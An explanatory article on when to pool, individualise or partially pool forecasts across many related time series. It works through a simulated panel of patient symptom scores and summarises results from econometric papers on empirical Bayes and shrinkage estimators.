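# Pooled versus individualised forecasting of many related time series

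## What are pooled, individualised and partially pooled forecasts?

Pooled and individualised forecasting are two ways of predicting many related time series at once. A time series is a sequence of measurements of one thing over time, such as the weekly sales of one product, the monthly inflation rate of one country or one patient's daily mood rating. Retailers, central banks and clinics usually hold hundreds or thousands of series of the same kind, and forecasters must decide how much the data from one series should influence the forecast for another.

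A pooled model has a single set of parameters for all the series. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are estimated from the data, such as an average or a slope. An individualised model is fitted to one series, using only that series' own history. Partial pooling lies between the two, giving each series its own parameters but pulling them towards those of the population.

Several fields came to this choice independently and gave it different names. Economists have the longest tradition of analysing such data, though mostly to estimate effects rather than to forecast. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) point out in *Forecasting with panel data* that most economic forecasters still fit a separate model to each unit, or a small model of a few variables.

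### A panel of symptom scores

A set of N series, each with observations at T points in time, is a panel. Suppose a clinic asks N = 100 patients to rate their symptoms every evening on a scale from 0 to 10. Each patient's scores vary around a personal mean with a variance of 4, so a typical evening's score lies about 2 points from that patient's usual level. The personal means differ too, but by less. They average 5 across the population and have a variance of 0.5, which puts a typical patient's mean about 0.7 points from 5. In symbols,

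yᵢₜ = μᵢ + εᵢₜ,

where yᵢₜ is the score of patient i on day t, μᵢ is the patient's personal mean and εᵢₜ is the day's random fluctuation. In this simplest version the fluctuations are independent from one day to the next and from one patient to another.

A score picked at random from the whole panel has a variance of 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The share of this that comes from differences between patients, called the intraclass correlation, is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. That is low for data of this kind. A review in the *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research covered 20 papers, most of them diary studies, and found a median of 0.40, with 15% of the values below 0.20. *Real-Time Symptom Ratings Using Ecological Momentary Assessment Versus Traditional Questionnaires* reported 0.62 for breathlessness in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary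 disease. The clinic's patients therefore differ less from one another, relative to their daily ups and downs, than most real patients do, and any result that depends on the ratio of 0.5 to 4 will be different for a panel like the one on breathlessness.

Heterogeneity is the variation between series in their true parameters. In the example it affects only the means, but it can also affect how a series responds to another variable. Chevance, Perski and Hekler (2020), in *Innovative methods for observing and changing complex health behaviors*, cite a year-long study in which people on average reported less stress at the end of days with physical activity. When participants were analysed individually, only 15 of the 69 had a statistically significant association. That does not prove that the other 54 were different, since one person's record may be too short or too noisy to establish a real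 effect. It is similarly difficult to tell true heterogeneity from noise wherever people fit models to individuals.

Heterogeneity is a difference between series, while stationarity is the absence of change within a series. A series is stationary if its mean, variance and dependence over time stay constant. Each patient in the example has a stationary series, even though the patients have different means. Real ratings are often not stationary. In the breathlessness study, scores were highest in the morning, fell through the day, and were lower on the second day than on the first. But as the textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* points out, anyone who makes predictions must assume that something does not vary with time.

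To judge a forecasting method, the forecaster estimates its parameters on training data and measures its errors on separate test data, which should come later in time. The usual measure is the mean squared forecast error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, taken here over all patients and test days. In the symptom panel, even a forecaster who knew every personal mean exactly would have an error of 4, because the daily fluctuation is unpredictable. Methods can therefore differ only in how far their error exceeds 4.

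A low error on the training data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. A model with a separate parameter for each day of the week, fitted to one week of a patient's scores, reproduces that week perfectly and forecasts next Monday by repeating last Monday's score. The forecast therefore includes last Monday's random fluctuation, and next Monday's score will have its own, so the expected squared error is 4 + 4 = 8, twice the minimum achievable. Fitting noise that will not recur is called overfitting. The risk rises with the number of parameters and falls with the number of observations used to estimate each one.

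### One model, a hundred models, or something between

Suppose one patient's first four scores are 7, 4, 9 and 6. An individualised model that consists only of a mean forecasts 6.5, the patient's own average. A pooled model of the same form averages the scores of all 100 patients and forecasts close to 5 for everyone. A partially pooled forecast falls between 5 and 6.5, and it is closer to 5 when the patient's own average is noisier. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the pooled average shrinkage.

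The same scheme covers models with predictors. Pesaran and colleagues write the outcome of unit i in period t as

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢ′xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where αᵢ is an intercept, xᵢₜ is a list of predictors and βᵢ holds the slope for each. The predictors may include covariates, which are variables other than the series' own past, such as age, dose or weather. They may also include earlier values of the series itself. Whatever is in the list has to be available when the forecaster makes the forecast, so today's weather can help to predict tomorrow's score but tomorrow's weather cannot, unless someone forecasts it first.

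An individualised forecast estimates αᵢ and βᵢ by least squares from the T observations of series i. A pooled forecast uses one α and one β for all the series and estimates them from all N × T observations. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (Kutta, Schumann and Dette, 2025) defines the two estimators this way, without intercepts for simplicity, and compares their squared prediction errors averaged over the N series.

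Partial pooling adds an assumption, usually that each series has its own parameter drawn from a group-level distribution. Hamis, Forslund and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems*, where the data determine both the individual parameters and the distribution's mean and standard deviation. In the symptom panel, the group-level distribution has mean 5 and variance 0.5. A real forecaster would have to estimate these two numbers from the patients. When the spread of the series determines how strongly the estimates are pulled toward the group mean, the method is called empirical Bayes.

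The vocabulary of the different fields lines up roughly as follows.

| Strategy | Econometrics | Machine learning and business forecasting | Psychology | Bayesian statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of parameters | pooled estimation | global model, cross-learning | nomothetic model | complete pooling |
| Separate parameters for each series | individual or unit-specific estimation | local model | idiographic model | no pooling |
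| Own parameters, pulled towards the population's | empirical Bayes, shrinkage | one kind of hybrid | hierarchical or mixed-effects model | partial pooling |

Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, use "global" and "local" strictly to describe how a model's parameters are estimated. They warn that "local" also has an older, unrelated use in statistics, for methods such as local linear regression. Under their definition, the same type of model can be either local or global. For example, a neural network is local if it is trained on one series and global if it is trained on ten thousand. A global model can also be simple, such as a linear model that predicts each series from its own past with the same coefficients for all series. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) gives the older name for this model, pooled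 regression.

"Fixed effects" is the most confusing term, because its meaning depends on the field. In econometrics, a fixed-effects model gives every unit its own intercept and makes all units share the slopes. Kutta and colleagues note that most panel models in practical use have this form. Psychologists who fit mixed-effects models use "fixed effects" for the trend that all patients share and "random effects" for each patient's deviations from it. *Latent Similarity Gaussian Processes* (Yacoby, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way. Machine-learning forecasters would call the econometric model a hybrid of individualised and pooled forecasting. It is not partial pooling in the sense of the table, because nothing pulls the separate intercepts towards one another.

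### Sharing parameters is not modelling interactions

A single model for everyone can still give each person a different forecast. The pooled mean of the symptom panel gives everyone the same forecast only because it has no inputs. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2021) separates two steps. First, a learning algorithm takes data and returns a forecasting function. Then the forecasting function takes the observed part of a series and returns its future values. A local algorithm uses one series at a time and may return a different function for each. A global algorithm uses the whole set and returns a single function, which the forecaster applies to each series' own past.

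A pooled model can give patients different forecasts even though it uses the same parameters for all of them. An autoregression, for example, predicts a series from its own previous values. In the simplest case, the forecast is an intercept plus a slope times yesterday's value. Suppose we fit one such model to the symptom scores of all the patients. Two scores from the same patient have only the personal mean in common, so their covariance is 0.5, while each score has a variance of 4.5. With many patients, the least-squares slope approaches 0.5/4.5 = 0.11 and the intercept approaches 4.44. A patient who scored 8 yesterday then gets a forecast of 5.33 for today, and one who scored 3 gets 4.78.

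The slope of 0.11 is positive because a high score yesterday is weak evidence that the patient has a high personal mean. By construction, a bad day in this panel does not cause a bad day after it. A pooled function can use patients' recent values to pick up differences between them, without patient-specific parameters.

In these models, the forecast for one patient uses no other patient's recent scores. The other patients' data affect it only through the intercept and slope estimated in training. A multivariate model instead forecasts each series from the past of all N series together. *Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Latent Graph Inference* (2022) contrasts this with "global univariate" methods, such as the neural network DeepAR, in which the series share weights but each forecast depends on that series' own past.

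For the hundred patients, a pooled autoregression with one lag has 2 parameters and a hundred individualised ones have 200 in total. A linear multivariate model in which every patient's score depends on everyone's score from the day before has 100 × 100 slopes and 100 intercepts, or 10,100 parameters. If the patients are strangers, the slopes linking different patients would be zero and estimating them would only add noise. Some of these slopes would not be zero for members of one household, or for products that compete on the same shelf, where a promotion on one brand of coffee may well be the best predictor of next week's sales of another.

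According to Januschowski and colleagues, a model can be pooled, multivariate or both. For example, a model of how each patient's sleep and mood affect one another is multivariate, and it is also pooled if it has one set of coefficients for all the patients. Training on many series does not by itself connect their forecasts. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) notes that a pooled model usually forecasts the series one at a time.

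### Known patients and new patients

"Predicting a patient's symptoms" can mean forecasting tomorrow's score for one of the hundred patients in the training data, or forecasting the first scores of a patient who joins the clinic tomorrow. In the symptom panel, a known patient's next score varies around a personal mean with variance 4, and the forecaster can estimate that mean from the patient's past scores. A new patient's score varies around the population mean with variance 4.5, and the forecaster has no past scores to use. Forecasters call the second task a cold start. They also use the term for series with only a handful of observations, so the border between the two tasks is gradual.

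As Chevance and colleagues stress, the sample size for a known patient under an individualised model is the number of observations of that patient. For a new patient, the number of different people in the panel matters most. A hundred patients with 30 days each yield 3,000 scores but only 100 cases for estimating how much personal means vary between people, and another year of scores from the same patients would add no more cases.

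Testing a model on people who are also in its training data can make it look good even if it is useless for new people. Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, followed 24 students for up to a year and used phone data on movement, sleep and screen use to predict their daily ratings of mood and stress. Their pooled model did not receive the students' identities. When they split the daily records at random, so that the same student could appear in both the training and test data, the model explained between 14% and 38% of the variance, depending on the rating. When they kept all of a student's data out of the training set, the figure ranged from −11% to 1%, where zero is the score for always predicting the mean. The phone data probably helped partly by identifying students. A student's habits and average mood are both fairly stable,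 so a model trained on that student's records can link the two. With 24 students the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop appeared for every rating.

The more favourable of these two tests divides the days at random, so test days are scattered among training days. The model therefore fills gaps in a period it has already covered rather than forecasting the weeks that follow, which can be harder. A model that works for known people in this test may still not predict their future well.

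The choice of inputs can also limit a model to one of the tasks. Phanord and colleagues built a second version of their model, still trained on all the students together but with each student's identity as an input. It predicted better, and identity was its most important input, but that input is empty for a student outside the study.

A series can have plenty of input data but no example of the outcome to be forecast. Yacoby and colleagues use surveys that patients fill in on their phones to forecast whether a patient will make a suicide attempt, or go to a psychiatric hospital to avert one, within the next week. Many patients have answered surveys but have had no such event. An individualised model for one of these patients has no example of the outcome to learn from, and a hierarchical model falls back on the population trend, much as it would for a new patient.

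## When does pooling reduce forecast error?

In the symptom panel, individualised and pooled forecasts both have an error above the unavoidable 4. Individualised forecasts do because a short record gives a noisy estimate of the patient's mean, and pooled forecasts do because most patients' means differ from the population mean. A longer record reduces the noise but not the differences between patients. Pooling therefore does best when the series are short, and the theory shows how short.

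### Eight days in the symptom panel

Suppose a patient has T days of scores. The individualised forecast for the next day is the average of those scores, which equals the personal mean μᵢ plus the average of T daily fluctuations. Each fluctuation has a variance of 4, so the average of T independent ones has a variance of 4/T. The next day's score brings a new fluctuation, also with a variance of 4. The expected squared error is

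4 + 4/T.

The pooled forecast is the average of everyone's scores, which is close to 5. It misses the patient's own mean by μᵢ − 5. Squared and averaged over the patients, that difference is 0.5, the variance of the personal means. The expected squared error is about

4 + 0.5.

With four days of history, the individualised forecast has an error of 5 and the pooled forecast 4.5. With 30 days, the individualised error falls to 4.13 while the pooled error stays at 4.5. The two errors are equal when 4/T = 0.5, so the break-even length, the length of history at which an individualised model becomes as accurate as a pooled one, is T = 8 days.

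For forecasts that consist only of a mean, the break-even length is the variance within patients divided by the variance between them. This equals (1 − ICC)/ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. The symptom panel's ICC of 0.11 gives 8 days, the median of 0.40 in the review of diary studies gives 1.5 days, and the 0.62 for breathlessness gives 0.6 days. So in a panel like the one on breathlessness, a single rating from the patient would predict the next one better than the population average does. These figures assume independent days, and real symptom ratings need more days for a reason given below.

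Individualising too early can add more error than pooling for too long. A clinic that goes on pooling for years has an excess error of 0.5, which is 12.5% of the unavoidable error of 4. A clinic that individualises after one day has an excess error of 4, which doubles its total error.

The two methods have equal error at 8 days only on average over patients. For a patient whose mean is 8, the pooled forecast has an excess error of 3² = 9, and the patient's own average is better from the first day. For a patient whose mean is 5.2, the pooled excess is only 0.04, and the patient's own average needs 100 days to match it. If the personal means follow a normal distribution, the pooled forecast is still better for about 68% of patients at day 8 and about 39% at day 30, but the clinic does not know in advance which patients these are.

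The break-even time also rises with noise, from 2 days for a patient whose scores fluctuate with a variance of 1 to 18 days for one with a variance of 9.

### The general result for linear panels

Pesaran and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds for linear models with any number of predictors. In the January 2026 version of their paper they write the model compactly as

yᵢₜ = θᵢ′wᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

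Here the vector wᵢₜ contains a 1 followed by the predictors, and the parameter vector θᵢ contains the intercept followed by the slopes. The product θᵢ′wᵢₜ is the best possible forecast. The error εᵢₜ has variance σᵢ², which may differ between series, and σ̄² is the average of these variances. Each series' parameters are the population average θ plus a deviation ηᵢ, so θᵢ = θ + ηᵢ.

When the number of series N is large, the squared forecast error averaged over the series is

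- σ̄² + h/T for individualised estimation, and
- σ̄² + Δ for pooled estimation.

The term h/T is the error added by estimating each series' parameters from only T observations, and it does not depend on how much the series differ. The term Δ is the error added by ignoring their differences, and it does not shrink as T or N grows. Pooling has the lower average error when Δ is smaller than h/T, which means when T is below the break-even length h/Δ.

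If past errors have no influence on the predictors, h is the average over the series of

σᵢ² E(w′Qᵢ⁻¹w),

where w holds the predictors for the period to be forecast and Qᵢ is the average of wᵢₜwᵢₜ′ over the T training periods. In the symptom panel w is just the number 1, so Qᵢ is 1 as well and h = 4. In an ordinary period h is roughly the noise variance multiplied by the number of parameters. The model with a separate mean for each day of the week has seven parameters, which gives h = 28. After one week its error is 4 + 28/7 = 8, as found earlier. If the day of the week makes no difference to the scores, this model needs 56 days to catch up with a pooled one. An individualised model with more parameters has to wait longer before it pays.

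The heterogeneity term has two parts:

Δ = average of E[(ηᵢ′w)²] − q̄′Q̄⁻¹q̄.

The first part is the squared error from forecasting with the population's parameters instead of the series' own. It is 0.5 in the symptom panel. The second part is zero unless the parameters are related to the predictors, which is called correlated heterogeneity. In the second part, q̄ is the average of wᵢₜwᵢₜ′ηᵢ, and Q̄ is the average of wᵢₜwᵢₜ′ over all the series.

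The pooled autoregression for the symptom panel is an example, because its slope of 0.11 reflects the differences between the patients' means. The second part is 0.5²/4.5, or 0.06, which leaves Δ = 0.44. The patient's own average breaks even with this pooled model after 9 days instead of 8, because the break-even length depends on which two models are compared.

Pesaran and colleagues gave a simpler formula in a 2022 version of the paper, for predictors that are unrelated to both the errors and the parameters. The pooled error for series i is σᵢ² + x′Ωx, plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The vector x corresponds to w, and Ω is the covariance matrix of the deviations ηᵢ. With x = 1, σᵢ² = 4 and Ω = 0.5, the formula gives 4.5, the same value as in the symptom panel.

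The 2026 result rests on several assumptions:

- The errors have mean zero, are independent from one period to the next, and cannot be predicted from current or past predictors. Earlier values of the series may be among the predictors.
- The predictors are stationary and vary enough within each series to allow a separate regression.
- The deviations ηᵢ average zero and are independent of the errors.
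- The series are independent of one another. A heatwave that worsened everyone's symptoms in the same week would break this assumption.

The proofs keep T fixed and let N grow, which suits a panel of many short series. As T grows, the forecast error due to parameter estimation disappears, and individualised forecasts are on average at least as accurate as pooled ones, whatever the number of series. The relative increase in forecast error from pooling then approaches Δ/σ̄², which is 12.5% in the symptom panel.

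### How far the predictors are from their mean

An error in an estimated slope does little harm when the predictor is at its usual value, because the regression line passes through the average of the data. The harm grows with the distance from that average. With one predictor that is unaffected by past errors, Pesaran and colleagues show that h is

σ̄² + average of σᵢ² E[(x − x̄ᵢ)²/sᵢ²],

where x is the predictor's value in the forecast period, x̄ᵢ its average in the training data and sᵢ² its variance there. The smallest possible value is σ̄², when x equals x̄ᵢ.

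Suppose the clinic also records how long each patient slept, and every patient has the same average and spread of sleep. Then h is 4 after an average night, 8 after a night one standard deviation from the average, and 20 after a night two standard deviations away. If sleep affects everyone's symptoms equally, Δ stays at 0.5 and the break-even length is 8, 16 or 40 days respectively. Fitting a separate slope for each patient then adds forecast error, especially after the most unusual nights.

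If the effect of sleep differs between patients, however, as it may, the pooled error also grows with distance from an average night. If the slopes have a variance of 1, with sleep measured in standard deviations, Δ is 0.5 after an average night, 1.5 at one standard deviation and 4.5 at two. The break-even length then falls from 8 days after an average night to about 5 at one standard deviation and 4 at two. Unusual values of a predictor increase both the pooled and the individual error, so they favour pooling when the slopes are similar and individual models when the slopes are very different.

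### Simulated panels

To see how large the effects are in panels of realistic size, Pesaran and colleagues simulated 100 series of 20, 50 or 100 periods, 10,000 times for each setting. Each outcome depended on an intercept, the series' previous outcome and one other predictor, which together explained about 60% of the variance. Three levels of heterogeneity are relevant here:

- Low: only the intercepts differed, and the coefficient on the previous outcome was 0.775 for every series.
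- Medium: this coefficient ranged from about 0.44 to 0.94, and the effect of the other predictor varied too.
- High: the coefficient ranged from about −0.01 to 0.99, and the intercepts and the other effect varied more widely.

The table gives the average squared error of the pooled forecast divided by that of the individualised forecast. Values below 1 favour pooling.

| Heterogeneity | Predictors in the forecast period | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
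|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | one standard deviation from their mean | 0.744 | 0.997 | 1.065 |
| Medium | one standard deviation from their mean | 0.867 | 1.163 | 1.243 |
| High | one standard deviation from their mean | 1.049 | 1.455 | 1.572 |
| Low | at their mean | 0.864 | 0.985 | 1.010 |
| Medium | at their mean | 0.860 | 0.981 | 1.006 |
| High | at their mean | 0.819 | 0.964 | 0.994 |

With predictors away from their mean, the results follow the theory closely. Compared with individual forecasts, pooling cut the error by 26% when the series were short and similar, and raised it by 57% when they were long and very different. Pooled and individual forecasts had equal error at a series length of about 50 periods when heterogeneity was low, between 20 and 50 when it was medium, and below 20 when it was high. When the other predictor's effect was correlated with the predictor, the largest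 increase in error from pooling rose slightly, to 59.7%.

With predictors at their mean, pooled forecasts were never much worse than individual ones and often better, even for very different series. This is probably because the previous outcome is one of the predictors. Series with high intercepts stay at high levels, so the pooled coefficient on the previous outcome is close to 1, and the pooled forecast is close to the series' last value. That is about right for a series at its own average. Series above their average tend to fall back, some faster than others, and a pooled coefficient near 1 misses most of the fall.

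The forecast error that pooling adds also depends on how persistent the series are. In a separate calculation, for a model with only the previous outcome as a predictor and an error variance of 1, Pesaran and colleagues spread the coefficients evenly over a range of width 1. Δ was 0.117 with coefficients from −0.2 to 0.8, 0.211 with coefficients from −0.01 to 0.99, and 0.328 when the top of the range was almost exactly 1. Δ rose even though the coefficients varied equally in all three cases, because a series with a coefficient near 1 wanders far from its mean, and the error in its coefficient is then multiplied by a large value.

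In real panels too, a pooled model can have the lower average error and still be worse for most of the series, because the series with the largest errors dominate the average. Pesaran and colleagues forecast house-price inflation in 362 US metropolitan areas and the inflation of up to 187 components of the US consumer price index, always fitting the models to the latest 60 observations. Pooling reduced the average squared error by 8% for house prices and by 12% for consumer prices. It beat the individualised model in 61% of the metropolitan areas but for only 44% of the price components.

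### More patients or more days?

The figure of 4.5 for the pooled forecast in the symptom panel is an approximation for many patients. With N patients the exact expected error is

4 + 0.5(1 − 1/N) + 4/(NT).

The last term is the noise left in the pooled average. The factor (1 − 1/N) appears because the pooled average includes the patient's own scores, which pull it slightly towards the patient's mean. The table shows that N makes little difference.

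| Days per patient | Individualised | Pooled, 10 patients | Pooled, 100 patients | Pooled, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 4.65 | 4.52 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.50 |
| 8 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 30 | 4.13 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 100 | 4.04 | 4.45 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The break-even length is exactly 8 days for any number of patients above one. More patients make the estimate of the population mean more precise, but that estimate is already good with a hundred patients. The pooled forecast's remaining error comes from the gap between the population mean and the patient's own mean. More days keep reducing the error of the individualised forecast.

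Pesaran and colleagues repeated their simulations with 1,000 series instead of 100. With low heterogeneity and predictors away from their mean, the three ratios were 0.750, 1.000 and 1.065, almost the same as before. With high heterogeneity, they were 1.121, 1.514 and 1.617, so the extra series did not help the pooled model.

This applies to pooled models with few parameters. A linear pooled model with 300 parameters, fitted to 100 patients with 30 independent days each, would have an excess error of roughly 300 × 4/3,000 = 0.4 from estimation alone. With 1,000 patients, it would be 0.04. The number of series matters a lot for flexible pooled models, such as neural networks, and for patients with no history.

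### When one day resembles the next

The 8-day figure assumes that each day's fluctuation is independent of the last. Moods and symptoms usually carry over from day to day, so a week of scores from one bad spell gives less information about a patient's usual level than seven scores from separate months.

Suppose the correlation between fluctuations on consecutive days is 0.5 and halves with each additional day between them. For long series, the variance of a T-day average is then about 12/T, three times the 4/T for independent days. Thirty days of scores give about as precise an estimate of the patient's mean as 10 independent days would. The break-even length rises from 8 days to about 23.

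The break-even length of about 23 days applies directly to forecasts several weeks ahead, when today's fluctuation has faded. A forecast of tomorrow's score should also use today's score, by adding half of its deviation from the estimated mean to that mean. This halves the effect of any error in the mean, whether the mean is the patient's own or the population's, so the break-even length is still about 23 days.

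Pesaran and colleagues model persistence through earlier values of the series, because their theory requires independent errors. The persistence still makes the intercept of each individual regression harder to estimate.

### Very short and very long series

Economic panels often mix long-established series with new ones, and a method that helps the new series may harm the old. Clark and Huber (2026) studied this for local projections in *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series*. A local projection regresses an outcome some months ahead on an economic shock today, such as an unexpected change in interest rates, and on control variables. Each horizon has its own regression, and the coefficient on the shock is the estimated response. The regression for 24 months ahead cannot use the last 24 months of shocks, so short series quickly run out of data.

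They simulated 80 monthly series in four groups of 20, with similar responses to the shock within each group. Half the series had 500 months of data, and the rest had 100 to 150 months in one version of the experiment and 25 to 60 in another. Their preferred method, a form of partial pooling, sorts the series into groups and pulls each series' coefficients towards its group's average, more strongly when the series is short.

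The comparison was with separate regressions for each series, and the measure was the average absolute error of the estimated responses:

- For series of 25 to 60 months, the error was 76% to 90% lower, depending on the horizon.
- For series of 100 to 150 months, it was 45% to 53% lower.
- For series of 500 months, it was 5% to 7% higher.

The gains for the shortest series are less certain than they look. Each separate regression had 29 coefficients, so at these lengths Clark and Huber could compute it for only 19% of the combinations of series and horizon that had any data. The pooled method's error covers all the combinations with data, so the two errors are not based on the same cases. The simulated series also fell into four tight groups, the situation the pooled method is designed for. The errors are for estimated responses rather than forecasts, although both depend on how precisely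 the data determine the coefficients.

Clark and Huber also ran a version that pulled all the coefficients towards a single average for the whole panel. For series of 100 to 150 months, it still beat separate regressions, by 7% at the shortest horizons and 54% at the longest. For the 500-month series, its error was 24% to 60% higher than that of separate regressions, because these series were long enough for separate regressions to estimate each one's responses well, and the single average mixed four groups that responded differently.

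## How can a forecast combine the population with the individual's own history?

A clinic with eight days of scores per patient can use a weighted average of the population average and the patient's own average as its forecast. With the right weight, this forecast has a lower expected error than either average alone. Partial pooling methods differ mainly in how they find that weight.

### The weight on the patient's own average

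Let ȳᵢ be the average of patient i's T scores in the symptom panel, and let w be the weight on it. The forecast is

wȳᵢ + (1 − w) × 5.

The forecast keeps a fraction w² of the 4/T that comes from noise in the patient's average, and a fraction (1 − w)² of the 0.5 that comes from differences between patients. The noise is unrelated to how far the patient is from the population mean, so the two parts add up:

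excess error = w² × 4/T + (1 − w)² × 0.5.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

w = 0.5/(0.5 + 4/T).

The weight's denominator is the variance of the patients' averages, and its numerator is the part of that variance that reflects true differences between patients. The weight equals T/(T + 8), so the population mean counts for as much as eight days of the patient's scores. Eight days is also the break-even length found earlier. With this weight the excess error is 4/(T + 8), the same as for an individualised forecast with eight more days of data.

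| Days per patient | Weight on own average | Excess error, pooled | Excess error, individualised | Excess error, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1 |

Shrinkage helps most near the break-even length, where its excess error is half that of either alternative. Far from that length, one of the simple forecasts is nearly as good. Shrinkage reduces total error only modestly at any length, because the daily noise of 4 remains. At eight days the total falls from 4.5 to 4.25, about 6%.

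The patient who scored 7, 4, 9 and 6 averaged 6.5 over four days. That average gets a weight of 4/12, and the shrunk forecast is 5.5.

### From Stein to hierarchical models

A real clinic does not know the 5, the 0.5 or the 4 and has to estimate them. Song, Lee and Ng (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation in Heterogeneous Coefficient Panel Models*, trace the idea to the statistician Charles Stein. In 1956 Stein showed that separate averages are not the best estimates of three or more means. Another rule has a lower total squared error, whatever the true means are. Willard James and Stein published a simple formula in 1961. In the version that pulls towards the panel's average, each patient's deviation from that average shrinks by the factor

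1 − (N − 3)v/S,

where v is the noise variance of one patient's average and S is the sum of the squared deviations. With 100 patients and eight days, v is 0.5 and S is about 99, so the factor is about 0.51, almost the ideal 0.5. The guarantee needs normal noise and at least four patients, but no assumption about how the true means are spread. It covers only the total error, however, and some patients may get worse forecasts.

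Also in 1956, Herbert Robbins introduced empirical Bayes, which estimates the distribution of the unknown means from the data. In the symptom panel, the patients' eight-day averages have a variance of about 1. Subtracting the noise variance of 4/8 leaves about 0.5, the variance between patients. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris showed in 1973 that the James–Stein formula is a version of empirical Bayes with a normal distribution for the unknown means.

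Empirical Bayes treats the estimated population mean and variance as if they were exact. Hierarchical Bayesian models, which Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith developed for linear regression in 1972, assign probability distributions to both, and the forecast averages over their plausible values. The averaging matters most when there are few series, because the variance between them is then hard to estimate.

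### Shrinking a regression

A model with predictors has several parameters to shrink. Pesaran and colleagues use an empirical Bayes estimator from 1999, which has four steps:

1. Fit a separate regression to each series. This gives its parameter estimates θ̂ᵢ and its noise variance σ̂ᵢ².
2. Average the θ̂ᵢ over all the series to get the population estimate θ̄.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Ω̂ of the θ̂ᵢ around θ̄, as a measure of heterogeneity.
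4. Replace each series' estimates by Wᵢθ̂ᵢ + (I − Wᵢ)θ̄, where Wᵢ = (I + σ̂ᵢ²Qᵢ⁻¹Ω̂⁻¹/T)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix, and Qᵢ is the average of wᵢₜwᵢₜ′ over the training periods, as before. If the model is only a mean, Wᵢ is Ω̂/(Ω̂ + σ̂ᵢ²/T), the weight derived above. With several parameters, Wᵢ can pull the intercept strongly towards the population and the slopes only a little, or the reverse.

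Step 3 counts estimation noise as heterogeneity, so Ω̂ is too large when series are short. In the symptom panel with eight days, Ω̂ would be about 1 instead of 0.5. This raises the weight on the patient's own average from 0.5 to 0.67 and the excess error from 0.25 to 0.28, which is a small loss. With two days, the weight would be 0.56 instead of 0.2, and the excess error would be 0.72, worse than pooling. The estimator therefore suits series of 20 or more observations better than a patient's first days. With very short series, the forecaster should subtract the noise variance from Ω̂ before computing the weight.

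The fixed-effects estimator of econometrics, which lets only the intercepts differ, subtracts each series' own averages from its outcome and predictors and fits common slopes to all the deviations together. It then sets each intercept so that the line passes through the series' own averages. The random-effects forecast also has common slopes but shrinks the intercepts. It adds to the population's forecast a fraction of the series' average residual, and the fraction is

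Tσ_η²/(Tσ_η² + σ_u²),

where σ_η² is the variance of the intercepts and σ_u² that of the noise. In the symptom panel this is again T/(T + 8). Without predictors, the fixed-effects forecast is therefore the patient's own average and the random-effects forecast is the shrunk one.

### Averaging the forecasts themselves

A forecaster can also leave the parameters alone and average the pooled and individualised forecasts. In the 2022 version of their paper, Pesaran and colleagues derive the best weight on the individualised forecast as

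(Vₚ − C)/(Vᵢ + Vₚ − 2C),

where Vᵢ and Vₚ are the variances of the individualised and pooled forecast errors and C is their covariance. In the symptom panel Vᵢ is 4 + 4/T and Vₚ is 4.5. C is 4, because both forecasts miss the same unpredictable fluctuation. The formula then gives 0.5/(0.5 + 4/T), so for a mean it makes no difference whether the clinic shrinks the parameter or averages the forecasts.

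The methods do differ when there are several parameters. Suppose the clinic again uses sleep as a predictor, has eight days of data per patient, and forecasts after a night two standard deviations from the average. The table gives each method's excess error for a large panel, assuming the forecaster knows the variances.

| Method | Sleep affects everyone equally | Effects of sleep have a variance of 1 |
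|---|---|---|
| Individualised | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pooled | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Fixed effects | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Random effects | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Weighted average of pooled and individualised | 0.42 | 1.61 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.25 | 1.58 |

Random effects does well only if sleep has the same effect on everyone. Empirical Bayes does well in both columns because it gives the patient's own slope a weight of zero in the first and 0.67 in the second. The weighted average applies a single weight to the whole forecast, so it cannot weight the intercept and slope differently, but this reduces its accuracy only slightly.

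The weight on the individualised forecast can be the same for all series or specific to each. If past errors do not affect the predictors, the best common weight is Δ/(Δ + h/T), where Δ and h/T are the excess errors of the pooled and individualised forecasts respectively. If the predictors include earlier outcomes, the formula needs a correction, which Pesaran and colleagues estimate by fitting the two halves of each series separately. An individual weight uses the series' own noise variance. After eight days, a patient with a noise variance of 1 would get a weight of 0.8, and one with a noise variance of 9 would get 0.31. A patient's noise variance is hard to estimate from a short record, whereas a common weight can be estimated from all the series.

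Pesaran and colleagues compared all these methods in simulations of 100 series. The table shows each method's average squared error divided by that of the individualised forecast, for predictors one standard deviation from their mean. With low heterogeneity only the intercepts differ between series, and with high heterogeneity the slopes also differ widely.

| Method | Low, T = 20 | Low, T = 100 | High, T = 20 | High, T = 100 |
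|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.744 | 1.065 | 1.049 | 1.572 |
| Fixed effects | 0.752 | 0.972 | 1.388 | 1.540 |
| Random effects | 0.733 | 0.971 | 1.274 | 1.529 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.804 | 0.979 | 0.881 | 0.995 |
| Weighted average, common weight | 0.806 | 0.985 | 0.855 | 0.995 |
| Weighted average, individual weights | 0.800 | 0.989 | 0.786 | 0.993 |

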